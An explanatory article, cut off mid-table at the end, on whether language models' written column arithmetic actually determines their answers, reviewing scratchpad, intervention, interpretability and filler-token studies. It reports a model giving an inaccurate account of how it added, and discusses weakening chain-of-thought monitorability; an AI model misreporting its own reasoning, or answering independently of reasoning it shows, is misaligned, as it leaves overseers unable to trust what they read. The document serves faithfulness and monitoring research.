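# Whether written column-and-carry working determines language models' arithmetic answers

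## Column arithmetic on the page and the three ways an answer can arise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do arithmetic by writing it out. Given 467 + 335, a model can write the digits and carries of school column addition and then state a total. The written columns may record how the model reached that total. But models can also state many totals correctly with no working, so a computation inside the model might have given the same number whatever the columns contained. Whether the written working affects the answer matters outside arithmetic because some researchers hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning, which would be of little use if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Addition is a good place to study this because anyone can work out every correct intermediate value in advance.

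### One token at a time

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit, or several digits. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each token therefore depends on the user's question and on everything the model has written so far. If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same text always leads to the same continuation, so an experimenter who edits the text and gets a different answer can attribute the difference to the edit.

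A language model has a fixed number of layers with which to compute each new token, however hard the problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason why models struggled with long sums. A model that must answer 467 + 335 at once has to begin with the 8, which is right only because the tens column produces a carry, and the tens column does so only because the units column does too. The model therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. Nye and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate steps first, in what they called a scratchpad. The model then gets another pass through its layers for every token of working, and it can look up earlier results on the page instead of keeping them in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

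"Chain of thought" means any step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, including ordinary prose. A scratchpad is a chain of thought that follows a fixed algorithm, and here it consists mostly of columns, digits and carries.

While the model fills in the last column of its scratchpad, 467 + 335 is still part of its input, and it can still compute from those six digits. Any total it could have given immediately may still be available to it at the end of the working.

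### The column rule

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, writes the school procedure as three equations. Number the columns from the right, so that the units column is i = 0. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i, and cᵢ the carry that enters it, with c₀ = 0. Then:

```
rᵢ   = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ
yᵢ   = rᵢ mod 10
cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊rᵢ / 10⌋
```

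Here rᵢ is the column sum. The digit to write, yᵢ, is the remainder when rᵢ is divided by 10, and the next carry is rᵢ divided by 10, rounded down. Two digits and a carry add up to at most 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers. Multiplication by a single digit follows the same rule, with a product in place of aᵢ + bᵢ, and the carry can be as large as 8.

Filled in for 467 + 335, a column-by-column layout that Dalton uses gives this working:

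```
Units: 7 + 5 + carry 0 = 12; write 2 and carry 1.
Tens: 6 + 3 + carry 1 = 10; write 0 and carry 1.
Hundreds: 4 + 3 + carry 1 = 8; write 8 and carry 0.
Final answer: 802
```

Nye and colleagues use a barer layout, which keeps only the digits still to add, the part of the answer found so far, and the latest carry after a letter C. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) includes a fuller version that writes out each column sum, for instance 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 for the units of 128 + 367. The layout affects any later experiment because it determines how many places on the page show or imply the same carry. In the working above, the first carry appears at the end of the units line and again in the tens line, and it can also be inferred from the 12. In Nye and colleagues' layout, it appears once.

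The columns also may not match the tokens the model receives. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) point out in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, does not split numbers into single digits. Such a model may therefore receive 467 as one token, while the working treats it as three digits. Nye and colleagues put spaces between the digits to make each one a separate token.

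### Three routes to 802

Suppose a model writes the working above and answers 802.

The model may have calculated the answer from the steps on the page, taking the 1 from the units line, adding it to 6 and 3, writing 0, and moving left to the next column. This is the written route. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) compares the written values to variables in a program. Later steps use whatever value is stored, so overwriting a value should change everything that depends on it.

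The model may instead have calculated 802 inside its layers, directly from the question, and would have given 802 whatever the written steps contained. On this internal route, the column working is correct but does not affect the answer.

The model can also take the copying route, repeating a result already written in the working. The page then determines the answer, although the model calculates nothing from the steps. Every scratchpad ends with a little copying. As Akyürek and Akyürek note, once the digit to write for each column is on the page, all that remains is to gather the digits. When a model has just calculated 2, 0 and 8 column by column, gathering them is the last step of the written route. It is the copying route only if the steps that led to the copied result make no difference, which can easily happen when someone gives the model a completed working.

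Dalton leaves open similar possibilities for a model given finished working. The model may calculate from the text, extract an answer from it, or check against it. Checking would be a hybrid, in which the model compares its own total with the one on the page.

All of these give 802, so correct workings beside correct answers are no evidence for any particular route, however many such pairs there are. Wrong workings beside matching wrong answers are only weak evidence. A model that loses the first carry in its internal calculation could well write "carry 0" and then answer 792, and the two errors would agree because they share a cause. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that an intermediate result may correlate with the output without affecting it.

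Separating the routes requires changing the written working while keeping the question fixed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) argues that if a mistake inserted into the working changes the final answer, the model is probably not ignoring the working. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies the same idea using causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a question on an answer into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through the reasoning steps. A large direct effect corresponds to the internal route. The indirect effect covers both the written route and the copying route, since both pass through the page, so this split is too coarse for column arithmetic.

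### Changing the first carry

Researchers make such edits by teacher forcing. The term comes from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the correct preceding text rather than its own guesses. In experiments on trained models, it means supplying text as if the model had written it, then letting the model continue or measuring the probability it assigns to a given continuation. This works because the model generates each token from the text so far, and supplied text occupies the same place in its input as text it generated.

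If the carry from the units column in the working for 467 + 335 is changed from 1 to 0, correct arithmetic from that point on gives 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 in the tens column, with nothing to carry, then 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 in the hundreds, and an answer of 792. A carry into column i is worth 10ⁱ, so lowering it by one lowers the total by exactly 10ⁱ if the rest of the arithmetic is right. Lowering the second carry instead gives 702. Each altered carry therefore leads to one particular wrong answer when the later steps are correct, and checking for that answer is a much stricter test than checking whether the answer changed at all. Dalton applies the same standard to edits made inside the model, counting a changed output as a success only if it matches the answer expected from the changed carry.

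What an answer shows depends on where the text stops. Suppose first that it stops right after the altered carry, and the model writes the remaining columns itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure, altering a number, cutting the text there and letting the model complete it. An answer of 792 shows the written route, and the effect of the altered step on the later steps and the answer is called propagation. But forgetting to carry is an ordinary mistake that also gives 792 here, so an experimenter needs to know how often the model answers 792 when the working is unaltered.

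An answer of 802 is a recovery, meaning the model reached the right total despite the altered step. Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the model points out the error and unfaithful if it reaches the right number without mentioning the error. They also checked by hand that each altered number was essential to the result, because otherwise a right answer might mean only that the error was harmless. In column addition, the 10ⁱ argument guarantees that the altered number is essential.

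After a carry is altered, a model can still reach the correct total in more than one way. It may have worked out the whole total directly from the question. Or it may have repaired only the carry, by adding 7 and 5 again or by using the 12 still written in the units line, and then calculated the other columns from the page. In the second case, it relied on most of the written working. An answer of 802 therefore shows that the altered carry did not determine the result, but it doesn't show that the written steps had no effect.

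If the experimenter alters the same carry inside a finished working but leaves the later lines reading "write 0" and "write 8", the model has only to state the answer, and it may produce 802 simply by copying the digits 8, 0 and 2 from the page. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that such copying distorts published tests. Deleting the later carries and the final line would not fully solve the problem, because the answer digits themselves reveal the carries. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which concerns models that need not write from left to right, explains that when two digits sum to nine, an answer digit of 0 means a carry came in and a 9 means none did. The tens column of the example is 6 + 3, so the 0 beneath it shows that a carry came in, whatever carry the units line shows.

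| What stands on the page before the answer | Written route | Internal route | Copying route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct columns and a correct result | 802 | 802 | 802 |
| First carry changed to 0; the text stops there | 792 | 802 | no result to copy yet |
| First carry changed to 0; later lines still read 0 and 8 | 792 from the altered carry, 802 from a later line | 802 | 802 |
| Correct columns; stated result changed to 812 | 802 | 802 | 812 |

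The second row distinguishes the written route from the internal route, and the fourth identifies copying. The third does very little to tell the three apart, although it looks like a natural test of the carry.

### What the model can do without any working

An answer of 802 after an altered carry means more or less depending on how well the model adds unaided. Question-only accuracy is the share of problems that a model gets right when it must answer at once, with no working. To measure it, Dalton asks for the sum and tells the model to give only the answer. Garcia turns the comparison into a condition that any such study has to meet. Write acc for the accuracy with the working and acc∅ for the question-only accuracy. If

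acc − acc∅ ≤ ε

for some small threshold ε, then accuracy that survives altered steps reveals nothing about the steps, because the model can answer from the question. Garcia calls this the question-solvability confound, and holds that a study should first show a real gap between the two accuracies and only then interpret the effect of its edits.

A model that adds three-digit numbers perfectly without written working might still follow the working when it has some, and question-only accuracy cannot rule this out. A low score also doesn't show that the internal route contributes nothing, because a model that cannot produce all of 802 at once may still get the final 2, which needs no carry.

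A model can use different routes for different columns. Suppose it resumes after the altered carry and ends with 892. The 9 in the tens place follows from the written carry of 0. Since 6 + 3 + 0 produces no carry, the written working would not give the 8 in the hundreds place, but the question alone would. Plausibly, the model got the tens digit by the written route and the hundreds digit by the internal route. A test that counted only 792 and 802 would classify this answer as "other".

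Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step of a written working separately, under two conditions. To see whether a step is necessary, they keep the earlier steps intact and check whether changing it lowers the model's confidence in its original answer. To see whether it is sufficient, they corrupt the earlier steps and check whether the intact step can still move the model towards that answer. The first test is not enough for column addition, because if "carry 1" is changed but the 12 beside it is not, the carry may look unnecessary only because the model can still get it from the 12.

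## How models add without writing anything down

A model can ignore its written columns only on sums it can do without them. Researchers have traced what happens inside models that answer such sums immediately, and have counted where the errors occur. The internal method differs considerably from the one taught in school.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They split the model's activations into features, patterns of activity that each respond to something a person can describe, such as a number ending in 9. They then graphed how these features influence one another and the output. To find out what each addition feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0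 to 99.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the last digit, but exactly. Its main feature looks up the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare such features to the one-digit addition table that many people memorise.

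Together the two paths leave one answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and of 85, 95 and 105 only 95 is close to 92. If the size estimate is off by less than five, the last digit always identifies the right total. None of the features described is a carry, and the size estimate takes the place of the carried 1 in determining the tens digit.

The researchers also checked that the lookup feature affects the output. The feature is active even in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, and 6 + 9 ends in 5, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8.

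Haiku can also use a partial result without writing it down. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it answers 27 directly, whereas written working would include the 9. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed circuits that use 9 as an intermediate step.

### A method described afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced how it had produced this 95 and found the same features as before, so the reply was wrong about the model's own method. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add through a different process, so its explanation need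 not match its method.

Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer, and a token cannot influence the tokens before it, so the explanation could not have produced the 95. If Haiku had written the same sentence before the answer, it would have been part of the model's input when it chose the answer, and the model could have calculated from it. The result therefore should not be extended to working written before an answer. Haiku's reply does show that a model can write out the column method fluently for a sum it did some other way.

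### Carries that the model has not computed yet

Models can easily add two-digit numbers in one go. Longer sums are harder because a model writes the answer from left to right, but carries come from the right.

When a model adds two three-digit numbers, the tens column determines how far to the right it must look before it can write the hundreds digit. If the tens digits sum to 10 or more, they produce a carry regardless of the units, and if they sum to 8 or less, they never do. If they sum to exactly 9, as 6 and 3 do in 467 + 335, they produce a carry only if the units do, so the model has to work out the units as well. A run of such columns can make the first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the question. For instance, 55,555 + 44,444 is 99,999, but adding 1 to the second number gives 100,000.

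Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models take only one further column into account. Suppose a model is adding k numbers. Let tᵢ₋₁ be the sum of the digits one column to the right, and c_max the largest carry that could enter that column, which is 1 for two numbers. The model then has two candidates for the carry it needs:

```
⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋   and   ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max) / 10⌋
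```

A model that looks only at the hundreds and tens digits has two candidates for the carry into the hundreds, depending on whether the ones digits carry. If the candidates agree, the carry is certain; otherwise the model guesses. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so both candidates are 1 and the first digit must be 4. For 467 + 335, the tens digits sum to 9, so the candidates are 0 and 1, and a model that guesses at random will start with 7 instead of the correct 8 half the time.

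For two numbers, the digit sum can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only 9 leaves the carry undetermined. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predicted that a model using this heuristic would get the first digit right in (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4% of cases. They tested two open models that write one digit per token, on 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers. Google's Gemma-7B got the first digit right 97.1% of the time with no example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Mistral-7B was right 94.6% and 97.5% of the time, respectively.

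The match is less exact than it looks, because the prediction treats the 19 possible sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs one time in ten, so a model that guessed at random only in those cases would be right 95% of the time. A more direct test used 100 sums for each pattern of carries. When the tens digits did not sum to 9, both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When they did, Mistral got 77% and Gemma 81% with a carry from the units, and 71% and 86% without one. The errors occur where the heuristic predicts, but the models do clearly better than chance, so some information from the units column must reach the first digit.

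Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each digit from the model's activations when it produces the hundreds digit. The probes predicted the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. For the units digit, accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer, against about 10% for guessing. That fits a model that uses the tens column and has only traces of the units column.

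With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger, and looking one column ahead determines it less often. When a model adds four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible digit sums leave it uncertain. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls to 87.8%. Accuracy on whole answers falls much further, since every digit has to be right. With no example in the prompt, Mistral got 93.4% of two-number sums entirely right, 41.7% of four-number sums and 5.5% of six-number sums. The models did worse than the heuristic predicts when there were many numbers, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such sums in training.

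Meta's Llama-3 8B writes up to three digits as a single token, so on three-digit sums it has to produce the whole answer at once. It did so almost perfectly, and it got every sum right in which a carry passed through a column whose digits add up to 9. On six-digit sums it writes two tokens, and the first ends with the thousands digit. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds, where 3 and 6 make 9, into the thousands. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums of this kind. Llama can resolve a chain of carries within the digits it is about to write, but it doesn't reliably account for more than one digit beyond them.

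This makes some sums much more useful than others for experiments on written working. If a model usually gets the first digit of 467 + 335 wrong when it answers at once, but still reaches 802 after someone alters a written carry, it probably used the written working to correct the carry. In a sum where no column adds up to 9, the model might instead have worked out the answer directly from the question. The models in this study are small, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger ones look further ahead.

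### Digits that change without their carries

On paper, changing the units column can change the tens. Inside a model, the columns appear to be much more independent.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons, the individual components of a model's layers, that each handle one column. They ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished between different digit sums in a given column (for example, 7 + 1 from 3 + 4 in the units). They then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another. In a run on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units-column group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573.

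In Llama 3 8B, this kind of patch switched the answer to exactly the intended number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Most of the remaining probability did not go to answers with the wrong column changed, so the groups are fairly specific even where the patch was too weak to change the answer. However, the three groups together contained about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B on average.

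The groups also help make sense of an earlier account of arithmetic in language models. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models add with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 200 and 290. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues examined the highest-ranked neurons in Llama 3 8B and found similar patterns, which usually suited the neuron's column. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one for even results belonged to the units group. The check was small and qualitative, but it suggests an arrangement like Haiku's, in which different parts of the network compute the rough size and the exact last digit.

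They then tested patches that should create a carry. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The patched answer should be 582 if the units group also sends a carry to the tens, and 572 if it changes only its own digit. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of answers like 572 rose far more than that of answers like 582. Similarly, patches that should have carried from the tens into the hundreds mostly gave 528 rather than 628.

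So when a patch changes the units digit inside the model, the matching carry mostly doesn't reach the tens digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The tens group may instead work out its own carry directly from the digits in the question, which the patch left unchanged. Their method gives little evidence about where the carry is, because they picked the neurons using only sums without carries and could easily have missed the ones that respond to carries.

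A model's internal calculation responds differently from written working when someone alters a column. In correct column arithmetic, changing a carry causes a predictable change further left. The internal calculation can change one digit without affecting its neighbours, which gives totals that no consistent column working would produce.

### Small models that resolve the whole chain

The transformer, the type of network that all these language models use, does not impose the one-column limit. According to Bie, Dick and colleagues, theoretical work generally finds that transformers can solve basic arithmetic exactly. Quirke, Neo and Barez reported in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, first posted in 2024, that small transformers trained from scratch on addition and subtraction reached 99.999% accuracy. They attributed this to circuits that resolve cascading carries.

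A network can find the carries without working through the columns one at a time from the right. To find the carry into any column, it needs only the nearest column to the right whose digits do not sum to 9. If those digits sum to 10 or more, the carry is 1, and if they sum to 8 or less, it is 0. If every column to the right sums to 9, the carry is 0, because nothing is carried into the units column. A model that has sorted each column into "makes a carry", "stops a carry" or "passes it on" can therefore find the carries into all columns in parallel.

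General-purpose models learn addition as a tiny part of predicting all kinds of text, and many of them evidently learn something less reliable than the full method. But a model that had learned the full method could fill in a scratchpad without needing it to get the answer.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested large commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers and asked for the sum, telling the models to write just the answer. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, and all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code. In that setting it usually computed the sum with a short program. It still failed occasionally, either because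 it did not use the program or because it copied the result wrongly.

These accuracies are best read as an upper limit on what the models could do with no written steps. Bie and colleagues describe some of the systems as reasoning models, which can write steps that the user never sees before they reply. An instruction to write just the answer applies only to the visible reply. The models also compute a long answer over several passes through their layers, one for each token of the total.

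Most errors fell into two classes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted left or right by one or more places. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9, or fails to carry when it is 10. Starting the answer to 467 + 335 with a 7 is a close carry error, because the tens column totals 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. The two classes account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Opus mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers.

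Misalignment seems related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left, with a shorter last group if the length is not a multiple of three. It was significantly more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Opus misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places.

One-column lookahead only partly explains the close carry errors. When a column's own digits add up to 10, looking ahead one column is enough to detect the carry, but a rough estimate of size, like the one in Haiku, could still fall on the wrong side of the boundary. That may be why errors cluster around totals of 9 and 10, though Bie and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computations.

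Bie and colleagues tested whether the errors depend on one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, regardless of how it did on earlier ones, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns in random sums are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. With p at 1%, a model would get about 86% of such sums right. They set p for each model from its overall error rate on sums with exactly 15 close carries, then compared the position of the first error with the prediction. The fit was often close, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to make an error on the final close carry than the formula predicts.

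If errors are mostly independent, direct addition gets less reliable with each difficult column rather than failing at a fixed length. A model may therefore get one 30-digit sum right without written working and get a similar one wrong, so a single success or failure reveals little about which sums it needs the working for.

### More computation with nothing on the page

Newer models do more before they write. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models can do more without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and the base model is the model before it is trained to be an assistant. Developers try to lower perplexity anyway, because doing so makes models better in general. Some architecture changes also helped.

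draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that, in those tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

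draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs its activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Nye and colleagues proposed the scratchpad partly to make up for a fixed number of layers, and a loop adds depth without adding text. If the report is right, such a model might resolve carries internally that earlier models could resolve only by writing out the steps.

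Results about which sums models can do without written working go out of date quickly. We can infer little about a late-2026 model from a 2024 model's failure on 467 + 335 without working. A comparison between accuracy on the question alone and accuracy with altered working has to use the same model, and sums with the same length and the same pattern of 9s.

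## What written steps add to a model's arithmetic

With a scratchpad, a model doesn't have to work out the whole chain of carries at once. When it reaches the tens column of 467 + 335, the 1 carried from the units column is already written down, so it only has to add 6 + 3 + 1. In a well-designed scratchpad, each token takes a similarly small calculation on values already in the model's input.

Writing a value down also rounds it to definite digits, so a written carry must be either 0 or 1. Inside a model, an uncertain carry can be a pattern of activations between the patterns for 0 and 1, and the uncertainty passes to later layers. Nye and colleagues expected rounding the values to keep small errors from building up over a long calculation, but it also makes a wrong carry look as definite as a right one.

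### Sums longer than any in training

Nye and colleagues tested the scratchpad on models already trained on ordinary text, with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained these models further on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of 1 to 8 digits. The examples for some models included the digits and carries written out, while the examples for the others gave only the question and the total. The test included new problems of the same lengths and problems with 9- and 10-digit numbers.

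Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad could add numbers of up to 8 digits, while even the largest model without one could not. On 9- and 10-digit numbers, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one improved steadily as they got larger.

The two groups had the same sums and the same amount of training, so the scratchpad accounts for the difference. It isn't clear from this result which part of the scratchpad helped. The models that used it had seen the procedure in training, could read earlier values in their written working, and ran their layers many more times before giving a total.

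Akyürek and Akyürek put three worked sums in GPT-3's prompt, without training the model, and removed parts of the scratchpad to find out which ones mattered. Accuracy fell when they left out the digit to write and the carry in each step. It also fell when they kept the carry but removed its label, so that the step read 1 + 8 + 9 and nothing showed which number was the carry. Yet on questions in the ordinary format, such as "What is 134 plus 266?", GPT-3 did no better with the scratchpad than without it. The scratchpad helped when commas separated the digits, a format in which GPT-3's direct answers failed.

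### Four ways to write 128 + 367

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared formats under tighter control in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They trained a model of 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits.

| Format | What the model writes after 128 + 367 | Examples needed for perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Not reached; slightly over 85% with 10,000 |
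| Reversed | 594 | A few thousand |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, units first, then 495 | About 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | The digits still to add, the full column sum, the digit and the carry, then 495 | About 1,000 |

The reversed format has no intermediate steps, only the answer with its units digit first. Lee and colleagues explain its advantage with two lemmas. An algorithm that writes the leftmost digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, whereas one that writes the units digit first needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous column.

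An answer written in reverse, units first, does not show the carries, but the model can recover the carry it needs without going back to the units. For 467 + 335, the reversed answer begins 2, 0. Since 6 + 3 is 9, the 0 in the tens place means that 1 was carried in from the units, making 10, so 1 is carried to the hundreds. Each answer digit, together with the two digits above it, therefore determines the carry for the next column, so the reversed answer can act as working memory.

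Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with numbers of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits. The plain format needed more and more examples as the numbers grew, while the other three needed roughly the same number throughout. Counting examples makes the detailed scratchpad look more efficient than it is, because each of its examples is much longer. The models also struggled with numbers longer than those in their training, whereas Nye and colleagues' larger models got better at such sums as model size increased. The steps made addition easier to learn, but these small models did not learn a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

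Reversing the answer does not always help. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on a million sums of four numbers, and it learned faster with the plain format. In both formats it learned the leftmost digit first and the units last, the opposite of the order in which a person works them out. They found that training on scratchpads did not remove this kind of behaviour. A model can therefore write its columns from right to left without having learned them in that order.

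### Steps that are too large

A scratchpad helps only if each step is small enough. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models of about 10.6 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) to multiply by writing out partial products. For 84 × 32, the working lists 2400, 160, 120 and 8, then gives their total in a single step. For two three-digit numbers, that step adds nine terms. The model got the single-digit products and the zeros right but failed to add them up. After 100,000 training steps, accuracy was 100% on addition and subtraction but 8% on multiplication. The model has to resolve all the carries in the nine-term sum before it writes the first digit, which is the problem the scratchpad was supposed to remove.

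Division accuracy rose from 4.0% to 86.7% when Kasliwal replaced a method that relied on guessing large multiples with school long division, which finds the answer one digit at a time. The order of the training examples also changed, from easy to hard, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement.

### Multiplication with only the numbers left

Zhu and colleagues studied larger multiplications with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on about 90,000 problems for most sizes. When it had to answer directly, the model did poorly on three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger ones. With written working, its accuracy was nearly perfect. In the working, the model multiplies one pair of digits at a time, recording a digit and a carry, and then adds the partial products in pairs, a step that Kasliwal's format lacked.

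The model does not write these additions out in columns. It writes the sum of 79,233 and 3,018,400 directly, from left to right, as it would with no scratchpad. Every step of written working still relies on internal calculation, and a good layout keeps each calculation simple enough for the model to do.

Zhu and colleagues then deleted every word from the working, leaving only numbers and symbols. The step for 3 × 8, which had labelled 4 as the digit and 2 as the carry, became "3*8 4 2". Models trained on this version did about as well as those trained on the full text, and sometimes better. Akyürek and Akyürek had found that GPT-3 lost accuracy without its carry labels, but GPT-3 had only three examples to learn from. A model trained on tens of thousands of examples can probably learn what each number means from its position.

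The model could also store the numbers in its working without writing them as text. Zhu and colleagues replaced each pair of digit and carry with a single latent token, which holds a list of numbers. The list had 20 entries, ten for the possible digits and ten for the possible carries, with a 1 marking the right entry in each half. During training, they penalised the model for marking the wrong entries. For 8493 × 7, the model produced four latent tokens and then wrote 59451 in ordinary digits. Accuracy was almost identical to that of the full written working, and slightly higher when multiplying two five-digit numbers. So the model needs neither the wording nor readable digits in its working, provided that it can store the values and use them.

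A single token can hold only a limited amount. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total. When they merged neighbouring results into one latent token, the model had to do up to three times as much calculation between tokens. Its accuracy barely changed for values of one or two digits but fell almost to zero for larger ones.

These latent tokens were reliable partly because training specified exactly what they should contain. Other methods, including COCONUT, don't specify this. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing COCONUT's latent tokens had little effect on the model's reasoning. The tokens acted mostly as placeholders. A different method, CODI, seems to store real intermediate results, according to earlier work discussed in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). It is less clear whether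 they help. On school word problems, the earlier work found that latent reasoning raised accuracy by 4.88% compared with answering directly, while the 2026 paper found that it lowered accuracy by 2.4%.

Training can overcome the failure of direct multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared a model trained in the ordinary way, which failed at multi-digit multiplication, with one trained by implicit chain of thought, in which the written steps are gradually removed during training. The second model succeeded without writing any steps. Written working can therefore teach a model a calculation that it later does internally.

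### Extra tokens as extra computation

In most of these experiments, written working gave the model more tokens as well as more information. The model could use the extra passes through its layers to work out the total from the question, regardless of the digits it was writing. Lee and colleagues' small models eventually reached full accuracy even when their training scratchpads contained random digits and carries. Higher accuracy with a scratchpad therefore does not by itself show that the model uses the scratchpad's contents.

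One way to check whether the digits in the written columns matter is to replace the working with filler tokens (meaningless text such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100). The filler is the same for every question, so it contains nothing about the sum. If filler raises accuracy as much as columns do, the digits in the columns may be unnecessary.

Filler tokens such as dots can't do everything that written steps can. When a model writes "carry 1", a result from its last layer goes back in at the first layer, and the next calculation can build on it. Whatever the model calculates at a dot stays in its activations, where a later token can read it only in higher layers than the ones that produced it. More dots therefore allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. School addition is sequential, since each column needs the carry from the one before. But a model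 can also find all the carries in parallel and multiply many pairs of digits at the same time, and dots could in principle help with both.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use filler dots. They trained a small model on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which it is given a list of short strings of digits and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but its accuracy without them was low, even after five times as many training steps. In one solution that the dots make possible, the model adds one pair of strings at each dot, and its next layer looks for a third string that brings the total to zero.

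The models learned to use filler only when their training included written solutions whose steps did not depend on one another. Ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. On standard question-answering and mathematics tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

By 2026, many large models could use filler without any special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models multiplications of two four-digit numbers. In one condition the models answered at once, and in the other they answered after a count from 1 to 100. These are some of the results:

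| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|
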